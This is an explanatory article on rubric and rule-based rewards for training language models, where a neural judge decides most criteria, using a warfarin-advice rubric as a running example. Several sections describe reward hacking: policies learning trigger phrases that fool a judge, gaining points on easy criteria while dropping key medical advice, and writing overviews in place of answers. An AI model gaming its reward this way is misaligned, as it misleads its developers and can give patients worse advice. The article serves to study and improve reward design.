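# Rubric and rule-based rewards whose conditions are judged by neural networks

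## How a rubric reward works and where the judge enters

A rubric reward is a score for training a language model, computed from a written list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer states a drug's maximum dose or stays within a length limit. Developers adopted rubrics because much of what they want from a model in medicine, science or writing has no answer key. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards and the Rubrics as Rewards method both work this way, and many variants have followed.

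Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish the criteria, the evaluator that scores a response on each criterion, and the aggregation rule that combines the scores. The criteria are ordinary sentences, and the aggregation rule is usually a line of arithmetic. For a few criteria, the evaluator can be a short piece of code. For most, it is a second neural network, usually a language model acting as judge, which reads the response and returns true or false. The rules of such a reward are readable, but a reader can't tell from them what the judge will return.

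### Training a language model on a reward

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward function gives each response a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses with high numbers more likely and responses with low numbers less likely. Because the number is the only feedback, the algorithm makes the same adjustment even when a response scores high for a bad reason.

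*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known use of rewards computed by simple rules. At each training step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Each response was rewarded for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between prescribed tags. Over training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

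The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needed an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a response one should expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group, that is, with the other responses to the same prompt. The quantity that drives learning is the advantage:

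Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The training objective limits these changes by capping how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and by penalizing divergence from a reference copy of the model (the KL term).

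Only reward differences within the group matter. If all the responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy gets no training signal from the group, no matter how many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about coarse reward functions. The division also stretches small gaps to a standard size, so a group of two with rewards of 0.76 and 0.77 yields advantages of −1 and +1, just as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. Some developers leave the division out, including Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.

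### Why reward languages are kept small

A reward function could be any computer program, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. One such property is never giving full reward to an empty answer. A particular program may still be easy to analyze, and a language that permits only simple programs can make all of them easy to analyze. This is one reason to write rewards as short lists of rules, which a person can inspect and software can check.

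Robotics researchers were building rewards from explicit conditions well before language model researchers were. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) let a user build a task from four constructs: achieve a condition, do so while ensuring another condition, do one task and then a second, or do either of two. A user can write "Reach q, then reach p, while avoiding obstacle O and keeping some fuel" in one line, which a compiler turns into a reward. They restricted the language so that the compiler could work out partial credit by itself. The conditions are built from atomic predicates, functions that return true or false for a given state of the world, and a user may define one of these as "an arbitrary function". The functions in their examples are trivial, such as checking whether the robot is within a distance of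 one from point x, but the grammar also allows complex ones.

A judge can enter a reward machine at the same point. A reward machine is a diagram of states and transitions that tracks an agent's progress on a task, for instance "has visited the coffee machine, has not yet reached the office". Propositions such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" trigger the transitions, and a separate labelling function decides which propositions hold. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a common assumption that the simulator supplies this function. This is easy in a simulated office, where the simulator sets the coffee machine's position, but outside simulation it is a strong assumption. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, point out that most methods for learning reward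 machines assume perfect detection, which sensors and AI models rarely provide, and that detection errors lead these methods to learn incorrect machines.

A rubric for a language model belongs to this family, but a judge replaces the labelling function. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which each criterion is an atomic proposition about the response and a call to a language model determines its truth value. The rule "If the response warns of bleeding risk, add 5" is short and clear, but a neural network judges whether a response meets the condition, so what the rule rewards depends on that network.

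Closing the gap by proving the judge correct would require a precise statement of what "correct" means. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubted that anyone could write such a statement for many learned components. They asked what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and thought writing one might be impossible when the task amounts to a version of the Turing test. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for designing and analyzing AI-based systems, raises the same doubt about conversation in natural language. Judging whether a paragraph warns of bleeding risk looks like such a task, and the best available specification is the phrase "warns of bleeding risk" as a competent reader would understand it.

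Even with a specification, a judge would have too many possible inputs to test them all. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier which can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input, and that the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of up to 200 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses. This bound doesn't apply to a verifier that can study the judge's weights. Agarwal and colleagues are working on a method of this kind, which approximates a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with a much simpler machine. Their construction starts from a transformer with a single layer, which is far simpler than a working judge.

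Seshia and colleagues suggested avoiding this problem by leaving the learned component unspecified and stating what the whole system must do. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object, however it recognizes objects. This works only in part for rubric rewards. One can prove some properties of the total score that hold whatever the judge answers. But a requirement on the whole system, such as "the patient got good advice", is no easier to write down precisely than a single criterion such as "warns of bleeding risk".

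### The weighted formula and a patient on warfarin

The version of the arithmetic that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out is a good standard. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault. The verdict gₖ is 1 if the criterion holds of the response and 0 if it does not. Then

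R = [ Σ wₖgₖ over the positive criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over the negative criteria ] / Σ |wₖ| over all criteria

The reward is the sum of the weights for each good feature a response has and each fault it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This division keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

A patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether they can take ibuprofen, a painkiller that can itself cause bleeding. A rubric for the answer might have four criteria. Suppose a response warns clearly about bleeding, runs to 90 words, does not recommend ibuprofen, and suggests paracetamol without giving a dose limit.

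| Criterion | Weight | Source of verdict | Correct verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: warns of bleeding risk | 5 | judge | true | 5 |
| c2: names a safer alternative and its dose limit | 3 | judge | false | 0 |
| c3: under 150 words | 1 | code | true | 1 |
| c4: recommends ibuprofen without warning | −4 | judge | false | 4 |

The absolute weights add up to 13 and the response earns 10/13, or about 0.77. If the judge wrongly credits c2 because the response mentions paracetamol, even though the dose limit is missing, the reward becomes 13/13, the same as for a flawless answer. A verdict that credits a criterion the response does not meet is a false positive. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often make this kind of error, passing a criterion with several parts when the response satisfies only some of them.

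Code checks one criterion here, the word count. The judge decides the others, which carry 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 of the 13 points. A rubric's judged weight is the share of its total weight that a judge decides, in this case 12/13. A share this high is probably typical of open-ended questions, because code can check only surface features. Weng and colleagues deliberately sort each prompt's requirements, using code to check length limits, counts, required or forbidden strings and formatting, and a model to check whatever depends on meaning. Judged weight measures how much of the reward depends on the judge, not how accurate the judge is, and it can understate that dependence. If every response in a GRPO group is under 150 words, c3 adds the same point to all of them, so the judge alone determines which responses the training reinforces.

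Suppose the policy writes four responses in such a group, all as good as the one above and with the same correct verdicts. Each has a true reward of 10/13, so the advantages are zero and the policy should not change. If the judge wrongly credits c2 in one response, that response's reward rises to 13/13. Its advantage becomes +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they would be the same if c2 had a weight of 0.1 or 50. Without that division, they would be +0.17 and −0.06, and would shrink or grow with c2's share of the total weight. A low weight therefore protects less against judge errors than it appears to, at least when the responses are otherwise equal.

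*EvoRubrics* (2026) instead counts faults as deductions and divides by the highest positive score, here 9. Our response gets 6/9, and a short answer that recommends ibuprofen with no warning and no alternative gets −3/9, where the formula above gives 1/13. For a fixed rubric, one scale is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so both rank responses identically. They also produce identical GRPO advantages as long as the advantage calculation includes division by the standard deviation.

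*V-Rubrics* (2026) turns each fault into a condition to avoid and adds a veto, so a confirmed violation cancels the credit earned elsewhere. An answer that gives the alternative and its dose limit in under 150 words, but also recommends ibuprofen without warning, would score 4/13 under the weighted formula and zero under the veto. The veto fits the medical stakes better, but it also makes a judge's mistake more damaging. If the judge wrongly sees a c4 violation in our original response, the score falls from 10/13 to 6/13 under the weighted formula and from 6/9 to zero under the veto.

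### Reward hacking, and three questions to keep apart

Reward hacking occurs when the reward used for training rises while the quality the developer wanted stalls or falls. The training reward is called a proxy reward because it stands in for that quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy meets this condition only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any rubric is hackable in this sense, so the useful question is whether training will produce a policy that exploits it.

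Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the model before this round of training. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated among ordinary drivers but not after optimization. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to judges. They model the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. They define hacking as the average bias continuing to grow while the average true reward does not. This definition is broader because it can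 include a model that has merely stopped improving.

Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experimenters use a reference reward, a stronger measure of the intended quality that plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues take the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and feed them into the same rubric and formula. They call the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which still leaves room for error.

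When someone complains that a model has gamed its rubric, any of three things may have gone wrong. The first is that the rules may not match what their author meant. In the warfarin rubric, an empty reply earns 5/13 because it is short and recommends nothing. A brief answer that meets c1 and c2, avoids c4, and also tells the patient to stop taking warfarin earns 13/13 with every verdict correct. The rubric has no criterion against that advice, so a better judge would not help. The panel's reference reward would not reveal the problem either, because the panel scores the same four criteria. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong models to compare responses without any rubric. *Reward Machines* (2020) acknowledges that in robotics, too, a structured reward makes some tasks easier to specify, but the agent may still find unintended ways to score.

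Whether the judge applies the rules correctly is a separate, empirical question. In the case of the missing dose limit, the judge's verdict was wrong even though the rule was right. Experimenters can measure such failures by comparing the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of responses with those of people or a stronger panel, and counting false positives and false negatives (criteria that the response meets but the judge rejects).

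A judge that does well on an accuracy test may still be unreliable on outputs that training has shaped to score well with it. An error rate describes the responses it was measured on, and training moves the policy away from those. Suppose the judge credits c2 whenever a response says "do not exceed the recommended dose", whether or not it gives the dose, and one in a thousand of the untrained policy's answers contains that phrase. The flaw would barely show in an accuracy test. Yet in groups of 16, the phrase would appear in roughly one group in sixty. Each time, it would tend to earn an above-average reward, and the policy would become slightly more likely to write it again. A false positive is exploitable when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors that don't depend on what the response says mostly average out, and a flaw does no harm in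 training if the policy never writes its trigger.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. The company did use learned reward models for general requests, which rules could not judge, but it applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer risked reward hacking.

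## Published designs and what each leaves to the judge

DeepSeek limited its exposure to learned rewards by using them only near the end of training. Rubric reward designs use a learned model throughout training, with narrower questions intended to make it safer. The designs differ in how narrow the questions are and in whether a formula or the model turns the answers into a reward.

### From general principles to yes-or-no propositions

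DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was one of the first two systems, both from 2022. It had a list of rules and a reward model (a network trained to score responses) that checked for violations of a given rule. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Anyone could read the rules, but what counted as breaking one depended on how the annotators had applied it and how well the network generalized from their labels.

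Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of the human labelling with AI feedback. A language model compares responses against written principles, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI cite the principle "choose the response that is less harmful" and object that it leaves the model to decide what is harmful. They wanted to control which requests their models refused and in what style, and the principle is too broad to specify either.

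Both systems also put a second learned step between the rules and the reward. They use the rules to create training data for a reward model, which then does the scoring. Mu and colleagues argue that instructions can be lost in that step, as happened with their own human-labelled data. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of their reward model's training data, but the resulting policy refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the examples for harmless requests included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The team had to insert refusals by hand and train again.

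### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards feed a judge's answers directly into the reward, without an intermediate reward model for the rules. They start from a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three response types: a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the model can't help; a more sympathetic soft refusal, for someone who mentions self-harm; and compliance, for everything else.

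The judge, which OpenAI calls the grader, receives a response and one proposition at a time and must answer yes or no. The 21 propositions include "Response contains a short apology" and others about judgmental language, disclaimers and disallowed content. Mu and colleagues chose this format because they had found that language models were more accurate when answering single, specific questions than when rating a response against a whole policy.

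Researchers then wrote rules that sort responses into five classes according to which propositions hold. An ideal hard refusal apologizes, states that the model can't comply, adds nothing further and has no undesirable traits. A response with small style flaws falls into the next class down. The three lower classes are for unacceptable responses, illogical responses and any response with disallowed content.

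The system gets a probability for each proposition from how likely the grader is to answer "yes" rather than "no". To get the probability of a class, it multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define that class, then rescales the results for all five classes to add up to 1. If the grader were certain of every answer, each response would fall into exactly one class. If it is 90% sure of each of the three requirements for an ideal hard refusal, the product is 0.73 before rescaling. Multiplying is correct only if the propositions are independent, which seems unlikely because a grader that misreads a sarcastic apology will probably also misjudge the tone of the whole reply.

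The final reward is a sum:

R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is one of the proposition or class probabilities, of which there are between 18 and 23 depending on the response type, and wᵢ is its weight. R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. The weights come from a fitting procedure. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model writes four completions to order. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, these are a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that contains the disallowed content. The rules rank the four, and the procedure looks for weights that minimize the average, over pairs of completions, of

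max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

A pair stops contributing to the loss once the better completion scores at least 1 higher than the other. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the policy generally refused more harmless requests.

A reader can inspect the propositions, the ranking rules and the fitted weights. But the weights compensate for whatever the reward model R_rm scores highly, so they can be interpreted only together with that second network, which nobody can read. The total reward is the sum of the two parts, so a response that breaks a rule can still get a higher total than one that follows it if R_rm scores it high enough.

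The researchers marked the correct verdicts by hand on only 518 completions, then reworded the grader's prompts until it made fewer mistakes on those completions. They then tried graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. Each ranking error below is the share of comparisons in which the reward ranked a flawed completion above the ideal one.

| Grader | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking error, hard refusals | Ranking error, harmless requests |
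|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The large grader's accuracy varied widely between propositions. It was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request, which is the proposition closest to a judgment of overall quality. The researchers had tuned the prompts on these same completions, so accuracy on new responses is probably somewhat lower.

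A grader with 43.8% accuracy could still rank hard refusals with 5% error because the fit needs only probabilities that differ between good and bad completions, even if they fall on the wrong side of one half. The fit can also use R_rm and the propositions that the grader handles well. The ranking test was also easy, because a model had written the completions to display particular traits and OpenAI had used its rule-based grader as one of the filters that confirmed the traits were there.

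Training with Rule Based Rewards produced a policy almost as safe as training with human safety labels, with far fewer needless refusals. In OpenAI's tests, human evaluators compared three policies on 353 prompts. The policy trained for helpfulness alone avoided unsafe content in 93.6% of cases and needless refusals in 98.1%. Adding human safety labels brought these figures to 100% and 84.7%, while adding Rule Based Rewards instead brought them to 97.3% and 97.0%.

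Mu and colleagues also trained policies with each of the four graders, keeping the rules the same. Safety stayed roughly constant, but policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. With a small grader, the policy learned mainly to refuse.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

One list of 21 propositions can cover refusals because they are all alike, but it can't cover medicine. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model works from a reference answer to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The rubrics average seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about treating severe metabolic acidosis, one essential criterion is that the response recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

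The paper compares two ways to turn such a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge (GPT-4o mini) gives a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and a formula takes the weighted average:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is the verdict, and the weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. When there is only one criterion and code checks it, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward used for math problems. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the entire rubric, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

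In the warfarin example, a reply that omits the dose limit loses exactly 3 of 13 points under the weighted formula. Under implicit aggregation, no one can predict how much the omission will lower the score. The judge might overlook it in an otherwise well-written reply, and because the judge returns only a number, there is no verdict on the dose limit to find and correct.

A formula applies a badly worded rubric literally. One of the example rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print has a pitfall that reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a true verdict indicates a fault. In another, the pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a true verdict indicates a merit. Both carry a weight of −1. For their explicit runs, the researchers gave every pitfall a weight of +0.9 because they assumed that pitfalls describe something good,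 such as avoiding misinformation. If the overcorrection item went into that formula as printed, it would reward an answer for leaving the risk out. A judge that reads the whole rubric would probably work out what its author meant. A careful human reader would also catch the mistake, but 40,000 rubrics are too many to check by hand.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and got the strongest overall results from implicit aggregation. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They describe explicit aggregation as easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria,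 such as being concise and correct.

Part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy adapting to how GPT-4o mini grades, because that model both supplied the rewards during training and graded the evaluation. GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key, so adapting to a judge can't raise the score, and the gain there was much smaller. But the two tests measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the HealthBench gain comes from adapting to the grader.

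A further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts helps to locate the benefit:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer did barely better than having the judge compare responses with the reference answer directly. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge that goes into it. The weights mattered less, since removing the category labels in a separate comparison raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

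Rubrics also helped weak judges. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% on a medical evaluation when the judge had a rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

### Mixing judges with small programs

These rewards all use a language model to check every criterion, even where code would do better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its checklists cover 130,000 instructions that real users gave to chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote responses of varying quality. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways such responses could fail and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

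The larger model then acts as judge and scores a response from 0 to 100 on each item. The researchers average 25 scores per item, which reduces random variation but can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time. The model also writes a program to check an item when it is highly confident that code can do so exactly, such as checking whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. The program returns 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of the program's result and the judge's.

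The judge therefore determines half the score even on questions that code can settle. If a required keyword is missing but the judge gives 90, the item scores 45. This method would make the word limit in the warfarin rubric half judged, raising the judged share of the rubric's weight from 12/13 to 12.5/13.

One reason to keep the judge involved is that a program can precisely check the wrong thing. One response to an instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish was a jumble of fragments in several languages. The program gave it 100, while the judge with a checklist gave it 0. Without the checklist, the same judge gave 100 to both the jumble and a good translation.

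Viswanathan and colleagues trained their model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two responses. They sampled two responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them once, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on at least one item. The judge never scores the updated model's responses, so a new way of exploiting the judge earns no reward, unlike under GRPO. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a full-weight item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and stay on topic.

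The final version improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. Two of them, FollowBench and InFoBench, measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and the InFoBench score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training the original model on the same judge's overall ratings, also averaged over 25 samples but without a checklist, lowered these results to 70.3% and 76.1%. The difference must therefore come from the checklists and their programs.

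The evidence for adding code is weaker. On FollowBench, the full method scored 75.3%, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge. But when training started from the base model, with no instruction tuning, the version without programs did better, at 55.3% against 51.7%.

### Reward machines with learned labels

Robotics researchers have been making a similar change to reward machines. Newer systems use labels from sensors or neural networks instead of the exact labelling function that earlier ones relied on.

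In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts from a fixed set of recordings with correct labels for each proposition, such as whether the agent is at a red object. A classifier learns to predict these labels. The agent can then train on any reward machine built from those propositions and generate its own rewards without further supervision. It treats the classifier's output as true, so the policy pursues whatever the classifier labels as a red object.

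Parac and colleagues work through an example of how misleading even a good detector can be. A robot moves around a grid of 108 squares, two of which contain coffee machines. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, both when a coffee machine is present and when it isn't. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot has really found coffee is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

About a third of all detections are wrong, because there are 106 other squares where a false alarm can occur. Prob-IRM therefore keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and gives the agent the expected reward. It also learns the machine from the noisy records, and its policies performed about as well as those given a handcrafted machine.

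*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, as the labelling function. It too keeps a probability for each state, and it adds knowledge about how propositions constrain one another. For example, if a robot must unlock a drawer before opening it, one mistaken report of an open drawer isn't enough for the task to count as complete. In a simulation where a robot had to open a drawer and a window, policies trained this way succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 59% when the system treated every label as correct.

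Even with the correction, the success rate was only 53% when the robot had to close the drawer and window and lock both, compared with 97% for policies trained on true labels with the same reward machine. This was the only task that depended on recognizing a closed drawer and window, which the vision-language model labelled least reliably. Experts wrote the reward machines for all these runs, so errors in the rules can't explain the gap.

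This kind of correction would be hard to apply to most rubrics. Parac, Ardon and colleagues needed true- and false-positive rates for every proposition, which they estimated from correctly labelled recordings. OpenAI could do something similar for its 21 fixed propositions, and it measured the grader's accuracy on each. A criterion written for one prompt applies to only a few dozen responses, too few to estimate its error rates without labelling most of them by hand. Criteria such as "warns of bleeding risk" and "names a safer alternative" also don't constrain each other the way a lock determines whether a drawer can open, so one verdict gives little evidence of whether another is wrong.

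### Comparing the designs

Newer designs often leave even more to learned models. Shan and Shao's survey describes Rubric-ARM as learning its aggregation rule, and EvoLM and RLCER as revising their criteria or evaluators as the policy improves. Shan and Shao warn that such coupled updates can produce feedback loops and let the criteria drift. These updates also leave readers without a fixed text to check.

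| Design | Who writes the rules | Who evaluates the predicates | Who aggregates | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Developers | Reward model trained on human labels | The training reward, with no fitted ranking step | The rules and the human labels |
| Constitutional AI | Developers | No separate predicates: a language model compares whole responses | Reward model trained on the comparisons | The wording of the principles |
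| Rule Based Rewards | Developers | Language model, as probabilities | Fitted linear sum, added to a learned reward model's score | Propositions, ranking rules, weights, accuracy on each proposition |
| Rubrics as Rewards, explicit | Language model, from a reference answer | Language model, one criterion at a time | Weighted average | Criteria, weights, every verdict and the arithmetic |
| Rubrics as Rewards, implicit | Language model, from a reference answer | Language model, with no separate verdicts | The same language model | Criteria and the final rating |
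| Checklist feedback | Language model, from sample responses | Language model, plus programs for some items | Weighted average, used to pick the preferred response | Criteria, weights, item scores and program code |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Whoever sets the task | Classifier trained on labelled recordings | Reward machine | The machine, and the classifier's accuracy on labelled recordings |
| Prob-IRM | A learning program, from noisy records | Noisy sensors | Reward machine with state probabilities | The learned machine and the sensors' assumed error rates |
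| RM-VLM | Language model, or experts as in the policy tests | Vision-language model | Reward machine with state probabilities | The machine and the estimated error rate of each label |

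## What can be proved without knowing how the judge decides

A rubric reward with explicit aggregation is a short formula applied to a judge's verdicts. We can analyze it by treating each criterion as an uninterpreted predicate, an unknown function that might return true or false for any response, and keeping only the conclusions that hold whatever it returns. These conclusions hold even if the judge is inaccurate or the policy has learned to exploit it. However, they apply only to the verdicts, and the judge may return true for "warns of bleeding risk" when the answer contains no such warning.

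### Bounds that hold for any judge

For the warfarin rubric, let g₁ to g₄ be the verdicts on c1 to c4. The weighted formula becomes

R = [5g₁ + 3g₂ + g₃ + 4(1 − g₄)] / 13

Code computes g₃ and the judge returns the other three. There are only 16 combinations of verdicts, so a person could check each claim below by listing them.

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. It never falls when a verdict on a positive criterion changes from false to true, and it never rises when the verdict on c4, the fault, changes from false to true. Each verdict enters the sum once, so a wrong verdict shifts the reward by its criterion's weight divided by 13. Wrongly crediting c1 adds 5/13, missing a c4 violation adds 4/13, and wrongly crediting c2 adds 3/13. All three errors together make the reward 12/13 too high. This equals the rubric's judged weight, which is the largest error the judge can cause in the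 total.

| What is known about the verdicts | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13/13 |
| c3 is false (150 words or more) | 0 | 12/13 |
| c4 is true | 0 | 9/13 |
| c1 is false | 0 | 8/13 |
| c1 is true | 5/13 | 13/13 |

The exact part of this reward guarantees only the second row. An overlong answer can't get full marks, whatever the judge decides.

### Whether one criterion outweighs the rest

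An answer without the bleeding warning can outscore one that includes it, even though the warning (c1) has the largest weight. In the last two rows of the table, a response that meets only c1 earns 5/13, and one that fails only c1 earns 8/13. For answers with the warning to always score higher, the weight of c1 would have to exceed the combined weight of the other criteria, which is 8.

The same check works on published weights, and it can be done before training, without any responses. Gunjal and colleagues wrote that factual correctness must outweigh secondary aspects such as stylistic clarity. But they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one. In a rubric of seven criteria, the other six weigh at least 1.8 in total, so no essential criterion can outweigh the rest combined.

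*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the resulting problem compensation: a policy that misses the decisive criterion can make up the points on easier ones. The formula shows only that this is possible. To test how easily it could happen, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Consistent with this incentive, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark's case-specific rubrics, the kind it had trained on, from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

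The proposed remedy is to award points for a group of criteria only when all of them hold. Suppose that meeting c1, meeting c2 and avoiding c4 formed one group worth 12 points. A response that failed c1 could then earn at most 1/13, so c1 would dominate. But grouping can also magnify the effect of a judge error. Our answer with the missing dose limit would drop from 10/13 to 1/13, and a single false positive on c2 would then raise it to 13/13, a gain of 12/13 instead of the 3/13 it would gain without grouping.

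In the version the researchers used for training, the judge reads the grouped criteria and returns one verdict for the whole group. "All must hold" is then an instruction to the judge, and a proof about the formula cannot show that the judge follows it.

### How the aggregation rule changes what is provable

The range of a reward can depend on whether the code clips individual scores. Like EvoRubrics, HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone, which total 9 in the warfarin rubric. The scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes clipping only the average, so a single conversation can score below zero. An unclipped answer to the warfarin question could score as low as −4/9. If each score is clipped, a long answer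 that recommends ibuprofen without a warning scores zero whether or not it also names a safer alternative and its dose limit. Used as a training reward, the clipped score would therefore not reward the policy for adding that information to such an answer.

The bounds above also assume that a verdict is either 0 or 1. Many systems instead use the judge's confidence, often the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". This score has no upper limit, so no weight bounds what one criterion can contribute. Converting it to a probability restores the bound, but the weights can still misrepresent how much each criterion matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. If the judge's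 gain were 0.4 on c1 and 0.9 on c2, c1 would count for 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and c2 for 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so c2 would have more influence despite its smaller weight.

Fan and colleagues found that using correct labels to rescale the scores and equalize the gains reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Their method instead clips each criterion's scores to an interval estimated from the current group, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

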